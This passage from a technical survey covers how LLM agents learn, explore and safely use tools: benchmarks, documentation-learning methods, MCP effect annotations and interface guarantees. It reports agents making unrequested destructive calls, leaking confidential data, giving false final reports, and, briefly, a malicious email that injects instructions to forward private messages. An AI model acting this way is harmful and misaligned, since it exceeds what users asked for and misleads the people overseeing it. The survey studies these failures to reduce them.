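| Llama-3.2-3B | Altered | 5.3 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Altered | 7.6 | 12.9 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Altered | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 |

On *τ-bench*, the gains over imitation were between 1.8 and 5.8 points. The BFCL figures are less precise than they look. The percentages for ordinary conversations all fit a test set of 75, and if that is its size, a gain of 4 points is only three more successful conversations. The stronger evidence of improvement is that both methods beat imitation for every model in all eight environments.

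The altered conversations use the same simulated services as the ordinary ones, so they don't test unseen tools.

Another comparison suggests that the recorded results matter, not just the extra text. In the simulated web shop WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B completed 47.3% of tasks after imitation training. Training on explanations written without seeing the results of alternative actions lowered this to 25.0%, while training on explanations based on those results raised it to 58.2%. DPO on the same expert and alternative actions reached 53.1% before training collapsed. As in EffectWorld, marking actions as bad helped less than other uses of the data.

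The environment has to actually run the alternatives, and some of them could delete data or send messages, so the method is safest where developers can reset the environment afterwards.

### Varied tools and unexpected errors

In robotics, developers often vary a simulator's friction, lighting and sensor noise during training so the robot can cope with conditions it hasn't seen. *AgentRobustBench* applies this idea, called domain randomisation, to tools. The researchers took 4,000 training tasks and added typing errors to requests, reworded tool descriptions, inserted tools with duplicate names, or gave tools misleading names and descriptions. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the correct tool name and parameters.

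The training included no run-time failures. In the test, the harness intercepted the model's first tool call and returned an error, such as a timeout or malformed data, and the model had to try again. The table compares four versions of the model. The last column is the first column minus the published loss in accuracy.

| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy without errors (%) | Accuracy after a run-time error (%) |
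|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.8 | 37.1 |
| Imitation | 59.8 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks | 63.8 | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on varied tasks | 64.3 | 41.2 |

Reinforcement learning on varied tasks reduced the performance lost to run-time errors by about 27% compared with the same training on ordinary tasks. But training on ordinary tasks had made the model less robust, so training on varied tasks improved on the untrained model by only about 4 points. Imitation training nearly eliminated the model's ability to recover from errors.

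The researchers attribute the improvement to persistence. After an error, the model trained on ordinary tasks gave up without making another call in 380 of the 1,194 tests, while the model trained on varied tasks did so in about 240. The number of wrong calls rose slightly, from 428 to about 462.

Persistence is always right in this benchmark because the intercepted call never ran. In Li's experiments, where the first call could still take effect, retrying often caused duplicates. A model trained to persist could do worse in that setting, and this benchmark wouldn't show it.

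The 199 test tasks are separate from the training data, but the main results don't distinguish familiar tools from unfamiliar ones. Each task also requires only one correct call.

### Practising in a learned simulator

Writing a simulated service by hand takes a lot of work. Deshpande (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, trained language models to simulate the service instead. The models were trained on 239,403 traces from nine environments, including coding, customer service and web shopping. The simulator predicts the next response from the starting state, the available tools, the rules and the calls so far.

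Most language models write from left to right. For simulators, Deshpande prefers masked diffusion models, which start with blanks and can fill them in any order. In one example, a delivery's arrival date is fixed. The model fills in the depot first, then uses it to work out the service and fee, which come earlier in the record.

Agents with 1.2 to 7 billion parameters then trained in the simulator by reinforcement learning, using rewards based on deterministic checks of the state. Deshpande tested them on ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and AppWorld, whose tools were all new to the simulator. The largest gain over the untrained agents was 47 points.

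This is a stricter test of new tools than early experience or *AgentRobustBench* offers. It mainly tests the simulator, though, because an agent that practises with a simulated tool has seen the tool's description and many predicted responses before using the real one.

The main danger is that the agent learns the simulator's mistakes. In the ALFWorld experiment by Long and colleagues, almost none of the agent's successes in simulation also worked in the real game. Reinforcement learning in that simulator would have rewarded the unsupported `put` command every time it appeared to work. Deshpande's gains suggest that the simulators were accurate enough to be useful in at least some cases, but a high score in a simulator does not replace a test with the real tool.

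## Learning what a tool does by trying it

Training changes a model's weights, but an agent can also learn about a tool while its weights stay the same. It makes a test call, observes the result, revises a written description of the tool and reads the new description before the next call. If *d*ₖ is the description after *k* revisions, *x* the arguments of the test call and *r* its result, then

*d*ₖ₊₁ = revise(*d*ₖ, *x*, *r*)

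The description is ordinary text, so people can check it or give it to another model.

How much an agent can learn by trying a tool depends on why the tool is hard to understand. If a currency converter simply lacks a manual, a few calls may reveal almost everything about it. With a search engine, each call shows the ranking for only one query, so the agent can at best learn rules of thumb, such as which engine tends to find academic papers.

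### Correcting documentation by trial

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PLAY2PROMPT*, describe a system that tries out one tool at a time:

1. A language model guesses some arguments, reads the result or error message, and tries again until it has several calls that work.
2. For each working call, it writes a request that the call would answer, together with the answer.
3. It prefers clear requests that an agent gets wrong with the original documentation.
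4. It rewrites the documentation, tests each version on these requests, and keeps the version that leads to the most correct calls.

In one case, the documentation listed two required parameters, `start_date` and `end_date`. Their real names were `from` and `to`, and both were optional. The contradictory errors confused the model at first. It then found that it could leave both out, and eventually worked out the correct names.

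Play2Prompt gave the agent both the new documentation and the worked examples. On BFCL tasks that run the agent's tool calls, this raised average accuracy from 85.9% to 92.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 92.4% to 94.9% for GPT-4o. The Llama model's accuracy was 89.9% with the documentation alone and 90.8% with the examples alone.

An earlier system, EasyTool (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2024), shortens existing documentation. It cut the average length from 2,530 to 748 tokens on one collection of tools and from 3,881 to 103 on another. With the shorter text, ChatGPT's success rate on two difficult sets of requests rose from 15.0% to 52.8%. EasyTool does run its example calls to check that the arguments work, although Hallinan and colleagues criticise it for not running the tools. It doesn't explore behaviour that the documentation leaves out.

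### Tools without documentation

OpaqueToolsBench, which Hallinan and colleagues published in February 2026, tests agents on tools with little or no documentation. It has three environments:

- **BFCL-Opaque** has 150 tasks, such as looking up the weather, with two to four functions each. The benchmark replaces every function name with a label such as `function_1`. The hardest version removes all other documentation too, while two easier versions keep either the function's description or the names of its parameters.
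- **Chess** gives the agent several tools that each suggest a move. In one set, four tools each play well in one phase of the game and make random legal moves in the others. In the other set, three tools play at different strengths, with ratings of 1200, 1800 and 2400.
- **BrowseComp Domains** asks hard research questions. Nine search tools with uninformative names each cover a different part of a fixed document collection. A second version adds a tool that searches everything.

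The same paper proposes a method called ToolObserver, which learns from attempts at whole tasks instead of testing each tool separately. For chess and search, where the tools stay the same from task to task, it works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks with the current descriptions, which may be empty at first. The harness records its reasoning, calls, results and outcomes.
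2. A second model, the editor, reads these records in batches of ten. It also receives the correct answers or, for chess, a score for the position reached. It proposes new descriptions for each batch.
3. The editor compares the proposals and keeps the patterns that several batches support.
4. The agent repeats the tasks with the new descriptions, for up to three rounds. The final descriptions then stay fixed for the test.

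In BFCL-Opaque, every task has its own unfamiliar functions, so there are no training tasks. The agent attempts the task, the editor revises the descriptions without seeing the correct answer, and the agent tries again. This continues until the editor makes no more changes or ten rounds have passed. With no documentation, GPT-5 needed an average of 3.4 rounds.

In that hardest version, GPT-5 completed 80% of the tasks with ToolObserver and 44% with Play2Prompt. When the benchmark supplied descriptions but no parameter information, the agents scored 0% because they kept calling functions without arguments. ToolObserver raised the score to 86%, compared with 95% with correct documentation.

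ToolObserver also used 3.5 to 7.5 times fewer tokens than Play2Prompt on BFCL-Opaque. Play2Prompt tests hundreds of functions in advance, most of which are irrelevant to any given task. The saving may not extend to chess and search, where ToolObserver also works through training tasks beforehand.

The paper reports an average gain of 18.6% over the baselines across the benchmark, but the gains on chess and search were uneven. The table shows GPT-5's results.

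| Test | No documentation | EasyTool | Play2Prompt | ToolObserver | Correct documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess phases, best tool chosen (%) | 23.5 | 23.2 | 35.8 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Chess strengths, best tool chosen (%) | 24.9 | 24.9 | 0.25 | 29.1 | 100 |
| Nine search tools, correct answers (%) | 18.1 | 18.9 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| Nine search tools and a general one, correct answers (%) | 21.8 | 17.1 | 15.8 | 22.1 | 27.8 |

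In the last row, ToolObserver's gain over no documentation is about two of the 747 questions. On the nine search tools, the smaller GPT-5-mini did better with EasyTool (7.1%) than with ToolObserver (3.2%), a difference Hallinan and colleagues attribute to chance.

Play2Prompt's score of 0.25% comes from an incomplete description. The description gave a search depth for the two weaker chess tools but not for the strongest, and the agent nearly always chose the second best. The measure gives no credit for a good second choice, so the score was low even though the agent won slightly more than it had without documentation.

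### A few observations fit many rules

Some of the descriptions that ToolObserver learned are wrong. For example, the chess opening specialist plays well only while at least 26 pieces besides the kings remain on the board, but ToolObserver's description recommends it for "simplified positions, especially endgames", where its moves are random.

The true descriptions of the three rated tools differ only in strength, so the strongest should be the best choice in almost any position. Yet the learned descriptions recommend the weakest for forcing attacks and the strongest for careful defence. Hallinan and colleagues cite these differences as nuances that the method discovered. The agent chose the strongest tool in 29.1% of cases, below the 33.3% expected from random choice.

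The training signal may explain these mistakes. The editor received a score for the position after ten moves, and that score depended on the starting position, the opponent and every tool the agent had used along the way. If the agent happened to use a strong tool in lost positions, the tool could easily seem specialized for defense.

Even a clear result can fit several rules. If a function turns 2 into 4, it may double the number, square it or add two. Trying 2 again won't help, but trying 3 will, because the rules would give 6, 9 and 5. A test call is useful when the remaining explanations predict different results. If an agent tries an unfamiliar clean-up tool on a folder without subfolders, for example, it can't learn whether the tool also deletes files in subfolders.

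Rare behaviour is harder still to find. If a tool behaves differently on a share *p* of inputs, *n* random test calls all miss the difference with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each call to a tool independently has a 5% chance of revealing an exception to its usual behavior, there is about a 60% chance that ten calls will reveal none. Ten ordinary results in a row would therefore be weak evidence that the tool has no exceptions.

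### Searching among 28 unknown tools

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) measures how efficiently agents explore. Its simulated computer has 28 tools for jobs such as listing files and testing network connections. The benchmark gives the tools, their parameters and their output fields meaningless names, and replaces the words for success and failure. A call with the wrong arguments returns an error that lists the expected ones. Each episode has five tasks, so an agent can reuse what it learned earlier, and the agent can take up to 100 actions per task.

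In some tests, a quarter of the tool names moved to different tools between tasks. The hardest condition also had random timeouts and a ten-step limit on tasks. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each model solved all five tasks. Each model had 20 episodes per condition, so one episode is worth 5 percentage points.

| Model | Normal names | Scrambled names | Scrambled names that move | All difficulties |
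|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 90 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95 | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of 15 models | 93 | 32 | 23 | 3 |

The strongest models could learn the tools from their behaviour alone, although Gemini 3.1 Pro took 81 actions per episode instead of 25. The score counts only fully completed episodes. Claude Sonnet 5 completed none in the hardest condition, although it solved an average of 2.85 of the five tasks. A model can also score low because it gave up. GPT-5.4 ended every failed episode itself before using up its actions.

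When names moved, an agent with a record of the old names could have found the missing tool quickly. Suppose three names have changed places:

| Name | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `fn_a` | List files | Search |
| `fn_b` | Read a file | List files |
| `fn_c` | Search | Read a file |

The agent wants to list files, so it calls `fn_a` and gets the search tool. According to its record, search used to be called `fn_c`, so it tries `fn_c` next and gets the file reader. The file reader used to be called `fn_b`, which now lists files.

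In ScrambleToolBench, seven names change places at a time, so this method needs at most six extra calls if the record is complete. If a task needs four of the 28 tools, the expected number of extra calls is

(1 − C(21, 4) / C(28, 4)) × 6 ≈ 4.25

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the probability that none of the four tools has moved.

The models rarely searched this way. After finding a moved tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried the next name in the chain within three actions in 11.0% of cases, compared with 10.8% for random choice. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 14.1% of cases, compared with 10.6% for random choice. With more reasoning, Sonnet wasted fewer calls but still didn't follow the chain consistently.

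Toh and colleagues calculate that at high reasoning effort the two models needed 5.6 and 7.5 times as many extra actions as the ideal method. Both models also used more actions than the minimum when no names had moved, so the moved names account for only part of the excess. Subtracting the excess that occurred without moved names leaves about 19 extra actions per task for Gemini and 21 for Sonnet, four to five times the ideal. Neither model had tried all 28 tools before the first change, so their records had gaps. Real services seldom swap names in a ring, so the test shows more about how well agents use their own notes than about how they would handle an ordinary software update.

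### When a tool stops working

A description can also go out of date after the agent has learned it. In one ScrambleToolBench episode, Qwen 3.6 27B had been using `fn_fc40` to search for files. After the function names were reassigned, the call returned empty results. The model assumed that it had the wrong file name and kept calling the same function with different patterns.

Written notes don't reliably prevent this. Toh and colleagues gave four models a table of tool behaviours that they could update at each step. The table raised the models' average completion rate by 14 points when tool names changed, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 called outdated names more often with the table than without it.

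Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested a different kind of change, in which tools keep their names but stop working. The test is based on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. An agent schedules meetings with three groups of five interchangeable calendar tools. Only one group works at a time, and calls to the others fail without explanation. The working group can change after turns 15, 40 and 65 of a 90-turn session. Ye saved each session before the second and third changes and continued it in several versions, including one without a change.

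The table compares the share of turns completed after turn 40 when the working group stayed the same and when a group that had never worked replaced it. "Accuracy" is the product of the shares of calendar calls that went to the working group after each change, averaged over all versions.

| Model | Completed, no change (%) | Completed, new group (%) | Accuracy, normal prompt | Accuracy, added instruction |
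|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 87 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 66 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 60 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 39 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

An agent can complete all its tasks and still have low accuracy. This happens if it calls one tool from every group on every turn, which scores 1/3 for each change, or 1/9 after two. GPT-5.5 came close to this strategy, which requires extra calls but protects against a tool that stops working.

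DeepSeek more often stuck with one group. In one session, it used the first group from the start and ignored both later changes. On turn 41 it noted "All failed", took a meeting time from a time-zone tool instead, and drafted the email anyway.

The added instruction told the agent to reuse whichever tool had just succeeded and to switch groups as soon as a tool failed. That strategy is almost the solution to the test, so the improvement shows that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could follow it, but not that they would find it themselves. Replacing the bare failure with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable hardly changed either model's accuracy, though Ye tried this in only five sessions with GPT-5.5 and four with DeepSeek. Plausible but wrong results would be harder to detect than either kind of failure.

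### Trying a tool without causing harm

A trial call has the same effects as any other call. The BFCL-Opaque prompt includes the advice that it's "better to experiment than to fail to respond", which is reasonable for functions that look up the weather. The tools that agents explore in ScrambleToolBench only read information. But if Play2Prompt explored an undocumented tool that closes customer accounts, its first working call could close a customer's account.

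A sandbox, a separate environment for testing, removes this danger if the tool can't change anything outside it. Restoring a virtual machine brings back deleted files but can't recall an email or payment already sent, so the sandbox also needs simulated services or test accounts. Labeling an environment "staging" doesn't isolate it, as the deletion of PocketOS's production database showed. The sandbox must also behave like the real service, or the agent will learn a description of the tool that is wrong in important ways.

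A dry run, in which a tool reports what it would do without doing it, is safe only if the tool supports it and the preview changes nothing. If an agent invents a `dry_run` parameter, the tool can ignore it and perform the real action. The preview must also follow the same rules as the action. For example, a `find` command tested without `-depth` can select different files once `-delete` is added, because `-delete` turns on `-depth`.

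Some tools have a harmless alternative instead of a dry run. Ye's scheduling test, for example, pairs `send_email` with `draft_email`. A draft lets the agent check the wording, but it may not reveal that the address belongs to a mailing list with 500 members.

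## Effect labels and other changes to the interface

An agent would have less need to try out its tools if each one came with a reliable description of its effects. MCP has supported such descriptions since March 2025 through tool annotations. Developers can also change the tool itself, for example by making repeated calls harmless.

### Four hints and their defaults

Four of the annotations describe a tool's behaviour. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines each one and gives the value the client in the harness should assume if the server omits it.

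| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool can make destructive changes, not only additions | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool can deal with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does | True |

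The defaults are cautious. A client should assume that a tool without annotations may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. These values are also correct for `run_command`, since a shell command can do all of that. Labelling it so gives a client no new information, and the client would have to treat `find . -name '*.tmp'` the same way as the version with `-delete`.

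MCP also defines "destructive" more narrowly than Kovalenko and Redchych do in their four types of effect. Their destructive type includes sending an email. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and sending an email only adds a message, so a developer could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false. A client that warned users only about tools marked destructive would then send the email without a warning.

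### Why the protocol calls them hints

The November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server's developers write its annotations, so they could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only by setting `readOnlyHint` to true.

Reviewers discussed this problem before the annotations came out, according to a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation it couldn't trust. Another participant argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. They reached a compromise in which each client decides how much weight to give the annotations.

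Clients mostly use annotations to decide whether to ask the user before a call. A client might skip the question for a read-only tool from a trusted server and show a warning for a destructive one. This works even if the model never sees the annotation, which is often the case, as Kovalenko and Redchych found with the first models they trained. Products make limited use of annotations. The closest example in the Model Context Protocol post was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on, and no client showed annotations in its approval prompts.

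A label on one tool also can't describe a risk that comes from combining several tools. A mailbox search tool may be harmless alone, but if the same session includes a tool that sends data elsewhere, a malicious email could contain instructions to forward private messages.

### What 98,291 tools declare

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines how developers use the hints, using a snapshot of the official MCP registry taken on 27 July 2026. The registry listed 18,688 servers. The study left out about half of them because they had no remote address, and querying them would have meant running their software. Of the other 9,234 servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and together they returned 98,291.

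One publisher, pipeworx-io, accounts for 45.0% of these tools and sets all four hints on every one, so the table gives the results with and without its tools.

| Share of tools | All tools (%) | Without the largest publisher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0 | 52.8 |
| All four hints | 61.7 | 30.3 |
| `destructiveHint` on a read-only tool | 52.8 | 26.0 |
| `destructiveHint` on any other tool | 12.9 | 11.7 |
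| Marked as destructive and not read-only | 3.1 | 3.2 |

`destructiveHint` has no meaning on a read-only tool, so only about one tool in eight has a meaningful value for it. A client should assume that a tool without the hint may be destructive, so the 3.1% is not an estimate of how many tools are destructive. Labels also vary little within a server. On the median server that uses them, 79.4% of the tools have the same combination of values.

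Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so the census doesn't show how many hints are true. Even honest developers would sometimes label the same tool differently. Four annotators labeled BFCL's functions for Kovalenko and Redchych, and disagreed about 11 of the 49 that change something.

### A booking that the hints can't describe

In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has 1,500 euros for a trip and books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total is 100 euros over budget. The agent cancels the hotel and then finds that the flight is non-refundable. Every hint on both booking tools could have been correct, but none could have shown the agent that it would be able to undo only the hotel booking.

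A tool that returned a price without booking anything would have let the agent add up the cost first. A reservation that expired on its own would have let it hold both and then release one. Developers can offer such tools through MCP but can't use the hints to declare them, so an agent has to learn about them from each tool's description.

The booking illustrates one of eight problems that Trofimov and Novikov list. Others include duplicated actions and consequences that remain after a cancellation, such as when a supplier has already acted on an offer that the agent withdraws. The hints address only duplication, and only partly. `idempotentHint` indicates that repeating a call is safe, but it doesn't supply an idempotency key or a way to check whether the first call ran. Since November 2025, MCP has also had experimental "tasks", which give the caller a handle for checking on a call. They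 help when a call's outcome is uncertain, unless the reply containing the handle is lost too.

### Labels without an instruction

An accurate label could still help if the model read it. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Kovalenko and Redchych added their own effect labels to the descriptions of BFCL's functions, using the names `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint`. They changed nothing else and didn't tell the models what to do with the labels. Seven open models and Claude Haiku 5.5 each went through the same 800 conversations with and without the labels. The table shows six of the eight models.

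| Model | BFCL score without labels (%) | BFCL score with labels (%) | Unrequested destructive calls without labels | Unrequested destructive calls with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 70.1 | 69.5 | 293 | 300 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 58.1 | 57.6 | 241 | 238 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1 | 48.4 | 201 | 193 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 42.0 | 256 | 301 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 6.4 | 7.2 | 266 | 260 |
| Falcon3-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 366 | 464 |

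None of the eight scores changed by more than 1.9 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. These counts are unstable; Haiku's count, for example, fell from 67 to 40 in the long conversations but rose from 24 to 37 in the ordinary ones.

The comparison could have missed a small effect. For Haiku, 54 conversations passed only with the labels and 60 passed only without them. With 114 changed verdicts, the two numbers would have to differ by about

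2 × √114 ≈ 21

before chance became an unlikely explanation. That is 2.6% of the 800 conversations.

The BFCL score was also unlikely to improve even if the labels made models more careful, because BFCL normally marks a turn as failed if the model stops to ask for permission. With the labels, Haiku asked a question instead of acting in slightly more turns (160, compared with 143 without them), as did Qwen3-8B (276, compared with 260). A better test would combine the labels with the scripted user who answers questions, but Kovalenko and Redchych tested the two changes separately.

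They also didn't test an explicit instruction, such as "ask before calling any function marked destructive". The nearest evidence comes from their simulated office, where the system prompt told the model to confirm irreversible actions. Training with labelled descriptions only slightly reduced unconfirmed calls in the unfamiliar shop. That model had 4 billion parameters, so a larger one might respond differently. They didn't run the test with labels on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and they didn't test Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1 at all. The researchers estimated that one run would have cost $87 with Opus and $193 with Fable, which their budget didn't cover.

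The labels may also have added little new information, since most models can guess that `rm` deletes something. A label might matter more on a function with an uninformative name.

### Changing the interface and nothing else

Labels had no clear effect on how agents behaved, but deeper changes to an interface can affect it. In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang gave the same model the same task with two versions of the interface. The service behind the interface, its starting state, the failure the harness introduced and the limits on the run stayed the same. The stronger version could expose more information or offer guarantees, but it couldn't perform the task for the agent. The models were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

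The table shows how much each addition changed the outcome, in percentage points. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Addition to the interface | Failure introduced | Outcome | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to resume an interrupted call | The connection breaks | Runs that recover | +100 |
| A lasting record of the call's progress | The running process loses its memory | Runs that recover | +100 |
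| Protection against repeated effects | The reply is lost after the action | Duplicate effects | −56.9 (−76.4 to −37.5) |
| Conditions that a write must meet | Data or permissions change after the agent has read them | Unsafe changes | −50.0 (−68.1 to −30.6) |
| A way to verify the outcome | The tool reports the wrong outcome | False final reports | −27.8 (−37.5 to −18.1) |

The first two results are nearly guaranteed by the setup, because an agent can't resume a call if the interface offers no way to do so. The two on duplicate and unsafe actions are more informative. In the unsafe cases, someone else might change a record after the agent reads it but before the agent's update arrives. The stronger interface applies the update only if the record is still the version the agent read. Otherwise nothing changes, and Wang counts that as correct if the task calls for it.

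Wang repeated these two comparisons with a persistent database. The weaker interfaces led to nine duplicates and three unsafe changes, and the stronger ones led to none.

Protection against duplicates helped GPT-5.6 Sol less than it helped Qwen and DeepSeek. Verification reduced false reports by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek but made no difference for GPT, which already worded its reports cautiously enough to avoid the error. Wang introduced the failures deliberately, so the figures measure each addition's effect when the failure occurs, and the benefit would be smaller in an ordinary deployment.

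### Why guarantees helped and labels did not

Wang's argument about states that look alike to the agent helps to explain the difference. For a charge that times out, let *h* be the history in which the charge went through and *h*′ the one in which it didn't, and let *A* be the set of safe next steps after each. Without a key,

*A*(*h*) = {stop}, *A*(*h*′) = {retry}

The sets have no step in common. An interface can solve this by giving the agent evidence that separates the two histories, such as a reliable status report. It can also add a step that is safe in both. With an idempotency key,

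*A*(*h*) = {stop, retry with the key}, *A*(*h*′) = {retry with the key}

and the agent can retry without knowing what happened. The label `idempotentHint: false` does neither. It correctly warns the agent that a retry may charge the customer twice, but both sets stay as they were.

In Wang's experiment, the stronger interface described these guarantees, and the software behind it enforced them by discarding repeated effects and rejecting outdated writes. The results are therefore evidence for describing and enforcing effects together, but they don't show what a description would achieve alone.

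The two experiments were also about different mistakes. BFCL's agents deleted or sent things that nobody had asked for, and an idempotency key wouldn't prevent that, because the first deletion already does the harm. Wang didn't test whether agents ask before acting. Neither experiment tried a client that holds every call marked as destructive until the user approves it. Such a client would address BFCL's problem whether or not the model had read the label.

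### Knowledge of services and general rules

Agents also get written guidance that goes beyond single tools. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds. The first is skills, which cover how to use a particular service. Each skill has a short file with the commands and required parameters, and longer reference pages that the agent opens as needed. The second is a "meta prompt" of ten general rules, five about safety and five about carrying out tasks. For example, the agent must never leak confidential information, and it must process every item, not only the first few.

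The test has 44 tasks on simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, documents and file storage. In 20, the score depends only on how much of the task the agent completes. The other 24 test safety, and an agent gets a negative score for a harmful action such as forwarding salary data to an outsider. An agent that does nothing scores zero.

Without skills, agents made more than a thousand errors by inventing commands. With both skills and the general rules, the combinations of model and harness completed 39 to 64% of the ordinary tasks, and their rates of unsafe actions ranged from 7 to 33%. Because these agents had both kinds of guidance, the figures can't show how much either contributed. They do show that agents can know the commands, have explicit safety rules in their context and still do harm fairly often.

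Models that completed more tasks weren't consistently safer. On OpenClaw, a harness that ran all six models, the top five completed 53 to 63% of the ordinary tasks, but their rates of unsafe actions ranged from 7 to 23%. OpenClaw also allows only a short list of shell commands. That limits what an agent can do to the computer, but the agent can still leak a confidential file through an email command it is allowed to use.

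Li and colleagues wrote the ten rules after studying 1,200 pilot runs on 40 tasks. Most of those tasks probably reappear among the 44 test tasks, so the rules may work better on this test than on new work.

### Showing fewer tools

Developers' guidance on tools for agents includes some measurements, mostly of the resources tools use. According to Anthropic documentation that Wang cites, tool definitions from a typical set of several servers can take up about 55,000 tokens before the agent does anything, and models choose tools less well as more definitions are loaded. Anthropic therefore offers a search tool that loads definitions when the model needs them. OpenAI warns in its documentation that having many tools adds cost and delay, and it lets developers restrict which tools a server exposes.

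Wang tested this too, with catalogues of 10 to 1,000 tools. One version of the interface showed every definition at once, and the other showed short summaries and loaded the full schema on request. The version with summaries used about 4,013 fewer tokens on average, and agents found the right tool about as often with it (1.4 points more). The test didn't measure whether agents understood what the tools would do.

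The Model Context Protocol post advises developers to annotate read-only tools as read-only, additive tools as not destructive, and self-contained tools as not open-world. Each annotation makes a client less cautious than it would be by default. A wrong annotation is therefore worse than a missing one, which at most leads the client to ask the user an unnecessary question.

### What the effective changes have in common

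The additions that clearly reduced errors either changed what could happen after a call, as idempotency keys and conditional writes do, or gave the agent a fact it needed and couldn't work out. For example, no model guessed a valid department name without the people-search service's list of departments. A label on `rm` supplies no missing fact and leaves the agent free to make the same call.

Wording alone can work if it tells the agent what to do, like the sentence Xu and Wu added about conflicts between documentation and code. A warning that leaves the decision to the agent is less effective. When Dip and colleagues' harness only attached a warning to a suspicious record count, most answers were still wrong.

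Enforcement also has drawbacks. Withholding those counts nearly eliminated wrong answers, but it also left fewer correct ones, because the agents mostly gave up. A conditional write or an idempotency key interferes less, since it stops only the outdated or repeated change and lets the rest of the task continue. But someone has to build it into the service, and an agent's developers often have no control over the services it uses.
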